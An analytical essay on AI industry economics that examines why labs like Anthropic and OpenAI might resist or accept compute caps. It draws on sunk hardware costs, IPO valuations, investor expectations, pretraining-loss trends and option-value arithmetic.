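Companies that have already invested in hardware have a strong reason to resist caps on it. If a rule limits how many chips a company may run, the company can't move the extra chips to another task. It could sell them or rent them out, but if the rule applies to everyone, few others will be allowed to use them. The company would lose close to the $20 billion in the example.

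A cap on single training runs would displace much less work. A $500 million run is 1% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, and a $5 billion run would be 10%. If a cap displaced 10% of the work of a $100 billion fleet and the affected chips earned 80% as much on other work, the company would lose $2 billion.

A training cap would also make a company's experiments less useful, since labs run many small experiments to learn how to train a much larger model. But the company would then be losing a better future model, and it might regret that just as much if it had no data centers and rented compute by the hour.

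A cap on all capabilities research falls between the two, and its cost depends on how regulators define "capabilities". Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would include everything an AI company does, which would make the cap work almost like a hardware cap. They propose a narrower definition, partly so that labs can use the remaining compute for safety and serving customers.

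Anthropic's recent behavior fits this pattern. It has the largest known non-cancelable contracts of any AI lab, yet in September 2026 Amodei called for leading labs to slow down together. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents. Both measures would let Anthropic keep using the chips it has to pay for. It did not propose a limit on its total compute.

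Anthropic may have had a simpler reason for its choice. It called compute one of the easiest inputs to verify, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), and a lab that cared only about safety might have suggested the same measures. Anthropic's plans also leave room for growth, since it intends to set up its own data centers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

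Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google should care even less about training caps, because they can charge for a chip whether the customer uses it to train a model or to run one. A cap would matter to them mostly if it left their largest customers unable to pay their bills.

### Local votes against data centers

Local governments can limit the supply of compute by blocking data centers. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local ballot measures that would restrict data centers. They sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

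Two days later, OpenAI announced new data-center commitments and AI policy recommendations (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted to reassure the public, although it had probably been preparing the announcement before the votes.

Money already spent on data centers is a poor explanation for why AI companies oppose limits on new ones. If a town blocks new data centers but leaves existing ones alone, capacity becomes scarcer and the owners of existing centers can charge more. The losers are companies that have bought land or ordered chips with nowhere to put them, and labs that are waiting for capacity. Microsoft has already cut its planned investment for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

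A local ban also does limited damage because a developer can often build in another town. American developers would not have that option under a national ban. The 20-megawatt limit in the proposed AI Data Center Moratorium Act is about $1 billion of capacity at Amodei's price. OpenAI's contract with TensorWave alone is for almost 23 times that much power, so the moratorium could stop OpenAI's suppliers from delivering what they promised if they had not yet built the sites.

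## What AI companies tell investors about growth

OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for the data centers they have ordered only if their revenue keeps growing or investors keep giving them money. Both companies therefore need investors to believe they will keep growing, and a limit on compute could weaken that belief.

### The finances of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic held the largest initial public offering (IPO) ever in November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81 billion, according to Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026). It had expected to charge $70 to $78 a share. The final price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Trading opened on November 19 at $111.50 a share, which briefly valued Anthropic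 at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its adjusted operating profit at 11% of that revenue and its cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.9 billion. Anthropic also reported a loss of about $80 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that this was an accounting effect of notes that convert into shares. The notes' cost rose on paper as the shares became more valuable.

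OpenAI is in a weaker position. It had $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). In June 2026 it filed for an IPO that could have valued it at up to $1 trillion, and The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026) reported that it might come as early as September. By December, OpenAI had postponed the IPO to 2027. It was also trying to raise $20 billion privately at a $1.25 trillion valuation but had found only about $11 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*.

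### What investors are paying for

Investors in Anthropic are paying almost entirely for growth. At its third-quarter rate, the company would make an adjusted operating profit of about $7.4 billion a year, and its IPO valued it at about 200 times that. If profit stayed at $7.4 billion forever and investors wanted a 10% return, the company would be worth only $74 billion, or 5% of its IPO valuation.

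That calculation gives too low a value, because a company that had stopped growing could also stop paying for research. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, according to Sacra's totals. If 70% of that went to research, as in the first half of the year, ending the research would save about $28 billion a year. Anthropic would then be worth about $350 billion, still less than a quarter of its IPO price, and only if it could keep its customers without improving its models.

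Anthropic has encouraged investors to expect a great deal of growth. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company has claimed a potential market of $30 trillion, about 450 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. It has also told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, according to Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

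Dario Amodei also expects compute to keep improving models. In the interview Lyall described, Amodei said that scaling up current models, with only occasional small modifications, would probably be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities). He was less certain that all AI companies would profit. He said that some companies' plans required $200 billion in annual revenue by 2027 or 2028, and that one unnamed competitor expected to go from a $74 billion loss to a profit within two years.

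Amodei's view is compatible with falling returns. If investors also believe that compute brings better models and that better models bring growth, they will see a cap on compute as a cap on growth.

### What Anthropic tells investors about regulation

Before an American company first sells shares to the public, it must file a document called an S-1 that describes its business and the risks it faces. According to Mills, the risk section is almost 70,000 words long in Anthropic's S-1 and fewer than 16,000 in Meta's. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of damage that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover.

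Anthropic also warned investors that the regulations it prefers could "slow our growth relative to competitors" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). In another passage, it said that standards for using AI to speed up AI development would apply to Anthropic itself and could "affect how and when we develop or release new models". So Anthropic expects that rules could slow its growth, both in absolute terms and relative to its rivals, and supports some of them anyway.

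One of Anthropic's warnings to investors helps explain why a company might resist a duty to report. Anthropic said that regulators had used its disclosures, and might use them again, to justify "more stringent requirements applicable to us compared to less transparent competitors". The trade associations that commented on the Commerce Department's reporting rule did not mention this risk.

However, these warnings are weak evidence of how likely a risk is. A company can get into trouble for leaving a risk out of an S-1 but rarely for including an unlikely one, so its lawyers have good reason to include unlikely risks too. Anthropic told investors about many ways regulation could hurt it, but the quoted passages contain no estimate of how much growth it would lose.

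Anthropic also sees political risks in talking about regulation at all. It told investors that its public positions could lead to "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use it for any lawful purpose. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that this dispute might lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. A company could therefore keep quiet about limits on computing power to avoid a fight with the government, even if it did not expect the limits to reduce its growth.

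### Why expectations matter before a limit binds

A simple formula shows why slower growth in the future makes a company worth less today:

value = cash flow / (r − g)

The cash flow is what the company will have left for its owners next year, r is the yearly return that investors require, and g is the yearly growth rate of the cash flow. The formula adds up the cash flows of all future years, counting later ones for less. If r is 10% and g is 6%, the company is worth $25 for each dollar of next year's cash flow. If g is only 4%, it is worth $16.67 for each dollar, a third less.

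A limit can cause most of this loss in value even if it won't constrain the company for years. Suppose investors expect growth to stay at 6% for five years and then fall to 4% because of a cap. The company's value immediately drops from $25 to about $17.80 per dollar of next year's cash flow, a fall of 29%.

These numbers are only an illustration, and the formula suits a steady company, such as an electric utility, better than a young AI company. It gives no sensible answer when growth is higher than the return investors require, and Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in three months. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) instead asked what a buyer would earn over ten years after paying $2 trillion for the whole company, if revenue from the second year on grew as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade.

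| Anthropic's revenue next year | Buyer's yearly return over ten years | What $1,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| $82 billion | 2.2% to 4.5% | $1,240 to $1,550 |
| $193 billion | 11.4% to 13.9% | $2,940 to $3,670 |
| (US Treasury bond, for comparison) | about 5% | $1,630 |

The lower revenue figure assumes that the third quarter's slowdown continues, and the higher one uses the slowest of eight growth rates that Cape Fear Advisors measured from the S-1. With $82 billion in revenue, Anthropic would still be growing, but the buyer would have done better with a government bond. At that price, a limit on computing power could badly disappoint investors even if the company kept growing.

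Large fixed payments make profits even more sensitive to changes in revenue. If a company expects $200 billion of revenue and has to pay $150 billion for compute whatever happens, losing 10% of its revenue cuts its profit by 40%, from $50 billion to $30 billion. According to Mills, Anthropic also disclosed that missing certain payments could allow other lenders and suppliers to demand their money early or cut off its compute.

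A fall in the share price can then make it harder to pay for compute. Anthropic's IPO raised enough to cover one year of its compute costs, according to *Anthropic's $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* (Cirrone and Chu, 2026). At a price one-third lower, the same shares would have raised $54 billion, less than the $70.7 billion due in the first year. Anthropic could still have paid, because by Mowshowitz's count it already had $131 billion. OpenAI spent far more than it took in last year, so it is less able to absorb such a shortfall.

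Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can do little to punish its managers by voting. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic must also by law balance profit against its public purpose. If investors dislike a limit that Anthropic accepts, their main option is to sell their shares, which would hurt employees who own shares and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

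### How markets have reacted to news about compute

Investors count on growing demand for compute. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in value because investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips than expected. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a reasoning model that competed with the best American ones. DeepSeek had built it on an earlier model, and said that the earlier model's final training run cost less than $6 million.

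In the simple formula, value falls 17% when expected growth drops from 6% to about 5.2%. A small change in investors' beliefs about compute can therefore greatly reduce a company's value. In this case the fear was premature. Nvidia's shares recovered within six months, and in October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

Nvidia's fall, though, is better evidence of how chipmakers' shares would react to a cap on computing power than of how Anthropic's would. Nvidia sells chips, so it loses if customers need fewer of them, whereas an AI company gains if it can train the same model for less. A cap would also reduce chip sales, but it would not make AI companies more efficient.

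Anthropic's own results have had a smaller effect. Its 45% growth in the third quarter disappointed some investors. But based on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, Mowshowitz estimates that the news lowered the company's expected value by only about 4%. He thinks traders already knew that Anthropic's models had been doing less well against OpenAI's.

Researchers could measure a rule's effect more directly by comparing the change in a company's share price with the change in the wider market just after surprising news about the rule. This would have been difficult for SB 1047. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price in 2024, and Alphabet and Meta made most of their money from advertising, so even a large change in the value of their AI models might barely have moved their shares. Anthropic's listing will make such tests easier.

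### Whether accepting a limit would signal that growth is ending

AI companies know more than investors about how much their next models will improve. A company has more to lose from a cap on compute if it expects extra compute to improve its models a lot. Investors might therefore take a company's willingness to accept a cap as a sign that it has run out of good ways to use compute. To avoid giving that impression, a company might fight a cap even if it would lose almost nothing under it.

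Suppose investors think there is an 80% chance that a company has strong prospects and is worth $1.6 trillion, and a 20% chance that it has weak prospects and is worth $800 billion. They would value it at $1.44 trillion. Now suppose that a company with strong prospects would accept a cap on computing power 20% of the time and one with weak prospects 60% of the time. If the company accepts, investors should lower their estimate that its prospects are strong from 80% to 57%. Its value falls to about $1.26 trillion, a loss of 13%, before counting any harm from the cap itself.

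Accepting a limit doesn't make a company look weak if investors think that companies with strong and weak prospects are equally likely to accept. Investors might think this when a company is known to care about safety, since it has another reason to accept. Obeying a cap that a government imposes on every company also reveals nothing about a company's prospects. The signaling argument is therefore strongest for a voluntary limit that one company adopts alone. It can't easily explain why companies would fight a law that covers all of them, though they might worry that publicly supporting the law would look like weakness.

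Anthropic's share sale is the best available test of whether investors take a call for slower AI progress as an admission that growth is ending. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially sent regulators a draft S-1. In September, while the company was preparing the sale, Amodei publicly called for slower AI progress. Two months later, investors bought shares at a valuation 55% higher than in May. If they had taken his call as such an admission, Anthropic could hardly have sold its shares above the expected price.

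The test is weak because Anthropic's revenue had grown quickly since May, which might have hidden a loss of value from Amodei's statement. Investors may also have doubted that a slowdown would happen. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, so its call for a slowdown had not yet required it to give anything up. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic's experience shows that a company can talk about a shared slowdown without scaring off investors, but accepting a binding limit is much harder.

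A company that accepted a binding limit could point to revenue from the models it already has. Anthropic told investors that it had underestimated how much compute it would need, so it may be able to grow for a while by serving more customers, unless the limit caps its hardware. But customers can leave if a rival has something better. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to several of its models being unpopular and a new OpenAI model being impressive. If only one company stopped improving its models, it would probably have this problem all the time.

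A shared limit would make it safer to stop. If every leading company halved its research compute, Anthropic would free about $14 billion worth of compute a year, nearly twice its adjusted operating profit. But it would still owe minimum payments under its contracts, so it would gain only if it could sell that compute to customers or sign smaller contracts later. Investors might also worry that a shared limit would help cheaper competitors catch up. They are investing in a company that says it must have the best models, and customers will pay less for the best model if others are nearly as good.

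Investors also have a reason to want some limits, because a serious accident could cost them more than slower growth. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes says that safety failures could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower releases and a loss of customers' trust. The growth formula can include such a risk. If h is the chance each year that an accident ruins the company, then

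value = (1 − h) × cash flow / [(1 + r) − (1 − h)(1 + g)]

If the company grows 6% a year and has a 2% chance of ruin each year, it is worth about $16 per dollar of next year's cash flow. A limit that reduced growth to 5% and the chance of ruin to 0.5% would raise that value to about $18, so investors would gain from it. If there were no chance of ruin to begin with, the same limit would reduce the value from $25 to $20. Whether investors should oppose a limit therefore depends on how dangerous they think AI is as well as how much growth they expect.

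OpenAI's investors might be harder to reassure, though some may want it to spend less. In December 2025, Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had become defensive when people asked how the company would pay for $1.4 trillion of infrastructure. A shared limit could let OpenAI spend less without falling behind, and Karpf notes that Altman responded favorably to Amodei's call for slower progress. But OpenAI has to persuade investors that it will grow enough to justify a $1.25 trillion valuation, so it has a stronger reason than Anthropic to avoid any limit that investors might mistake for a lack of confidence.

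## The pretraining slowdown that reversed, and the value of keeping options open

AI companies need investors to believe that their models will keep improving. That was in doubt in late 2024, because reports suggested that larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict text, were disappointing the companies that paid for them. A company that trusted those reports might have accepted a cap on training compute in 2025, expecting to lose little. In 2026, OpenAI's pretraining began improving several times faster than before. How much a capped company would have lost depends on whether that improvement needed larger runs.

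### Disappointing runs and the turn to reinforcement learning

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

GPT-4.5 did predict text better than earlier models. Its loss on OpenAI's test data was 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that the two companies later published. But OpenAI had meanwhile found another way to make models more capable, using reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, such as o1 and o3, to work through a problem at length before answering.

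Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 study of scaling laws, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect the effect of reinforcement learning. He compared models with similar losses but different abilities. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

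| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable because each company used its own test data. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. So in 2025, OpenAI had a good reason to spend its next dollar on reinforcement learning instead of a larger pretraining run.

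Overall progress sped up at about the same time. The best score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that developers also began using more compute to run their models, and that the models began writing out their reasoning. Progress did not speed up on one test, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused on that setting in reinforcement learning.

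The gains also reached the companies at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, a pseudonymous writer notes that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The writer suspects that Anthropic started using large-scale reinforcement learning later.

A cap on pretraining alone would have let a company make these gains, but a cap on all training compute would have been stricter because reinforcement learning would have counted toward it.

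### The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Companies normally keep these figures secret. Pachocki wrote that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were more urgent.

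The figures are "log-perplexity", which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains step by step. Give the model some text and look up the probability it assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln(pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i. Reversing the formula converts a loss L into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token, e^(−L). GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to about 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.761, or about 47%. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.732, or about 48%.

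Most of that improvement came in 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz observes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except with the larger GPT-4.5. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining.

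Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, measured the change for METR, a research organization that tests what AI models can do. They used data on 13 models, which OpenAI tested on the same sample of its own computer code. They fitted two straight lines to the losses, and the lines met in February 2026. Before that month the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterward by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

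Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of METR's later work, puts the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The shape of the curve may also be partly an artifact, because OpenAI had little test data and, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, changed how it splits text into tokens. If the figures don't correct for that change, the oldest models aren't comparable with the rest. Mowshowitz considered an artifact possible but unlikely.

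Anthropic published its own curve on December 4, and it shows a less clear break. Its models' loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. In 2026 it fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, or about 0.043 a year. The 2026 rate is about 2.4 times the earlier one, but the speed-up is smaller if one counts only released models, the best of which, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the contrast with OpenAI is partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

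### Why OpenAI's pretraining sped up

OpenAI may have been catching up. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the improvements it had been saving up, and then used the compute it had accumulated for larger and larger runs. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but thinks it should be the default explanation unless another is better.

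If gw is right, the flat years are weak evidence about the returns to compute, because OpenAI was not successfully using more of it. GPT-4.5 is consistent with this, since it was larger than other models released around the same time and had a lower loss. Raschka also thinks that pretraining never plateaued and that other methods just got more attention.

A cap on training runs would have blocked only part of this catch-up. OpenAI could still have fixed its problems and applied two years of research, but it might have had to give up the larger runs. OpenAI's chart plots loss against time, so it doesn't show how much those runs contributed. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

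The scaling law doesn't settle the question either. If compute alone had lowered the loss from 0.904 to 0.761, and the loss had no floor, OpenAI would have needed about 3 times as much compute with an exponent of 0.155 and about 31 times as much with an exponent of 0.05. A floor would raise both multiples.

It is also unclear how much the better pretraining was worth. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index sped up in early 2026. In a research note on December 5, three METR researchers suggested a possible explanation: models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work out a problem. Progress in that skill could raise test scores while the loss stays flat, and slower progress in it could hide gains in pretraining. If customers pay for capability, revenue won't necessarily grow seven times as fast when the loss falls seven times as fast.

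### Option value

A company in early 2025 could not have known any of this, so it had to decide how much to value keeping the option of larger runs open.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a breakthrough that would make a $100 billion investment in compute worth $300 billion. Without the breakthrough, the investment is worth nothing. A company that invests now gets back $30 billion on average, a loss of $70 billion, so it should not invest.

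Now suppose the company waits to see whether the breakthrough happens. Nine times out of ten it spends nothing, and one time in ten it invests $100 billion and gets back $300 billion, a gain of $200 billion. The right to wait and then invest is therefore worth $20 billion on average.

A cap that forbids the investment takes away this right, even though the company does not want to invest today. If there is a 70% chance that the government would lift the cap in time, the expected loss is 30% of $20 billion, or $6 billion. That is almost 800 times what Leading the Future had spent against Alex Bores by mid-June 2026, so a company that believed these numbers would find lobbying very cheap.

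The general formula is

cost of the cap = (1 − u) × n × P × (V − I)

P is the chance of the breakthrough, V is what the investment would then be worth, I is the price of the investment, u is the chance that the government lifts the cap in time, and n is the chance that the breakthrough needs more compute than the cap allows. The example assumes that n is 1. If half of all possible breakthroughs would work under the cap, n is 0.5 and the cost falls from $6 billion to $3 billion.

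A lower chance of success makes the option more valuable if the payoff grows enough to keep the average value the same. A 5% chance of $600 billion is worth $30 billion on average, the same as a 10% chance of $300 billion. But the right to wait is now worth 5% of $500 billion, or $25 billion, and the cap now costs $7.5 billion. A company can therefore have more reason to resist a cap when it is less sure that compute will pay off.

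Competition, by contrast, makes the right to wait less valuable. If every rival could make the same investment after the breakthrough, prices would fall and the prize might shrink to $150 billion. The right to wait would then be worth $5 billion, and the cap would cost $1.5 billion.

Option value explains opposition to compute thresholds much less well, because a company that crosses one can still invest. It might still worry that lawmakers will turn the threshold into a cap. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected cost is 5% of $6 billion, or $300 million. This is a large sum, but it depends on a guess about future politics.

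The people who run AI companies expect breakthroughs. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. But such advances might let a company do more with the compute it is already allowed, which would make n small and the cap only a small burden.

### How much compute the models of 2026 used

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan made the same statement in a post that day. McCandlish also said that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The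 figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

Kaplan went further and predicted that a company might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run, as AI makes research more productive. He and McCandlish both helped discover the scaling laws and co-wrote the 2020 paper, which makes their views striking. If they are right, a cap at 10^26 FLOP would have held Anthropic back surprisingly little.

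But Anthropic said only "most" and did not name the exceptions, which could include its most commercially important models. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, replied to backslashN that the statement would still be true if the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, took more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably took less. These are guesses, but Mythos and Fable are Anthropic's most capable models, so they are probably the largest. The statement also covers only released models, so it excludes the unreleased one with the lowest loss.

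A small model may also depend on a large one. Nesov suggests that Anthropic may have made Opus 4.8 partly by distilling Mythos 5. If so, a cap at 10^26 would have prevented Anthropic from making Opus 4.8 this way, even if Opus 4.8 itself stayed below the cap, because Mythos 5 would have exceeded it.

Even a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $100 million at MIRI's price, a small part of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Kaplan wrote that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and making synthetic training data. Anthropic could therefore accept a fairly low cap on each run and still have good reason to resist a cap on its total compute.

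Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, for the legal duties of large developers. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient and more of its models would come under the rules. Anthropic would still be free to train those models.

### Research under a cap

Under a cap, companies can improve their models only if they can still discover better methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, MIRI researcher Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute past discoveries had taken. Barnett listed 36 pretraining advances used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, then added up the computation in the original experiments for each advance and looked up how fast the researchers' hardware was.

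About half of the advances would have been possible even if no researcher could have used more compute than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2 in 2019. A cap of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, took only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips, which would cost about $40 at MIRI's price.

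A cap on hardware and a cap on operations would have blocked different advances. ZeRO, a method for spreading the training of a large model over many chips, took a negligible number of operations to develop, but the tests used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s, far above a cap of eight. Nine of the 36 advances took negligible computation, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and could be checked without training a full model.

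Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments, which may have used much more compute than the successful ones. They also leave out secret advances at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything after pretraining. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully.

The compute needed for research advances has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among those that took more than a negligible amount. If that continues, a typical advance will take about 10^24 FLOP in 2028. That is a tenth of a 10^25 FLOP cap, so the three caps between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP would not restrict most such experiments.

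A bigger difficulty is that some methods greatly improve efficiency only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A way of dividing a model into specialized parts might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher who could test it only at the smaller size might give up on it.

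Improvements that do work at small sizes have together made training much more efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or about 1.9 times as efficient each year. This is slower than the threefold yearly gain that MIRI cites, perhaps because small experiments miss methods that only work in larger models.

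Training after pretraining adds further gains. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, performance still improved about half as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall. A company under a compute cap should do better than that, because it could also lower its loss with better data and methods. However, Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models.

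### What a company would have given up by accepting a cap in 2025

A rough way to measure the cost is to ask how long a company would have to wait before better methods let it train the same model within the cap. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the delay in years is

ln(compute of the planned run / cap) / ln(3)

The table applies this to three runs. One uses 10^26 FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. Another uses 3 × 10^26, Nesov's figure for Fable 5. The largest uses 1.5 × 10^27, Nesov's guess for the big pretraining run Anthropic has planned for January 2027.

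| Cap on each run | Delay to a run of 10^26 | Delay to a run of 3 × 10^26 | Delay to a run of 1.5 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 years | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | none | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | none | none | 4 months |

If the cap also slowed research, so that efficiency took two years to triple instead of one, every delay in the table would double.

A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have forced some companies to train smaller models than they were already selling. By Andreessen Horowitz's count, at least three models from 2023 and 2024 had used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Companies could still have made useful models under the cap, since DeepSeek-R1, which alarmed Nvidia's investors in January 2025, took only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. But a company that accepted the cap when its competitors did not would have fallen years behind them.

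A cap at 10^26 FLOP would probably have let Anthropic train most of the models it released in 2026, unless those depended on larger models. It might have delayed Fable 5 by up to a year. Nesov estimates that new methods in 2026 made pretraining about three times as efficient. If so, Anthropic could now train a model as good as Fable 5 with about 10^26 FLOP, though Fable 5.2 would take more. The effect on OpenAI is unknown because it has not published how much compute its 2026 models used.

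A cap at 10^27 FLOP would probably not have restricted either company's training runs through the end of 2026. It would first have affected Anthropic's run planned for January 2027, if that run is as large as Nesov expects. A company that accepted this cap in 2025 would have given up only the option of larger runs later. At fivefold growth a year, a company that had just finished a run of 10^26 FLOP could expect to want 2.5 × 10^27 two years later.

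## Limits that AI labs proposed themselves in 2026

If only one company accepts a compute cap, it can fall years behind its competitors. In 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless called for limits on AI development. They mostly wanted limits shared by all the leading labs, and they preferred to restrict what models can do or how fast they improve, rather than how much compute a company may use.

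### Why a company may fight a limit alone and want a shared one

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to accept a limit. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented.

| | B has no limit | B accepts a limit |
|---|---|---|
| A has no limit | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A accepts a limit | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

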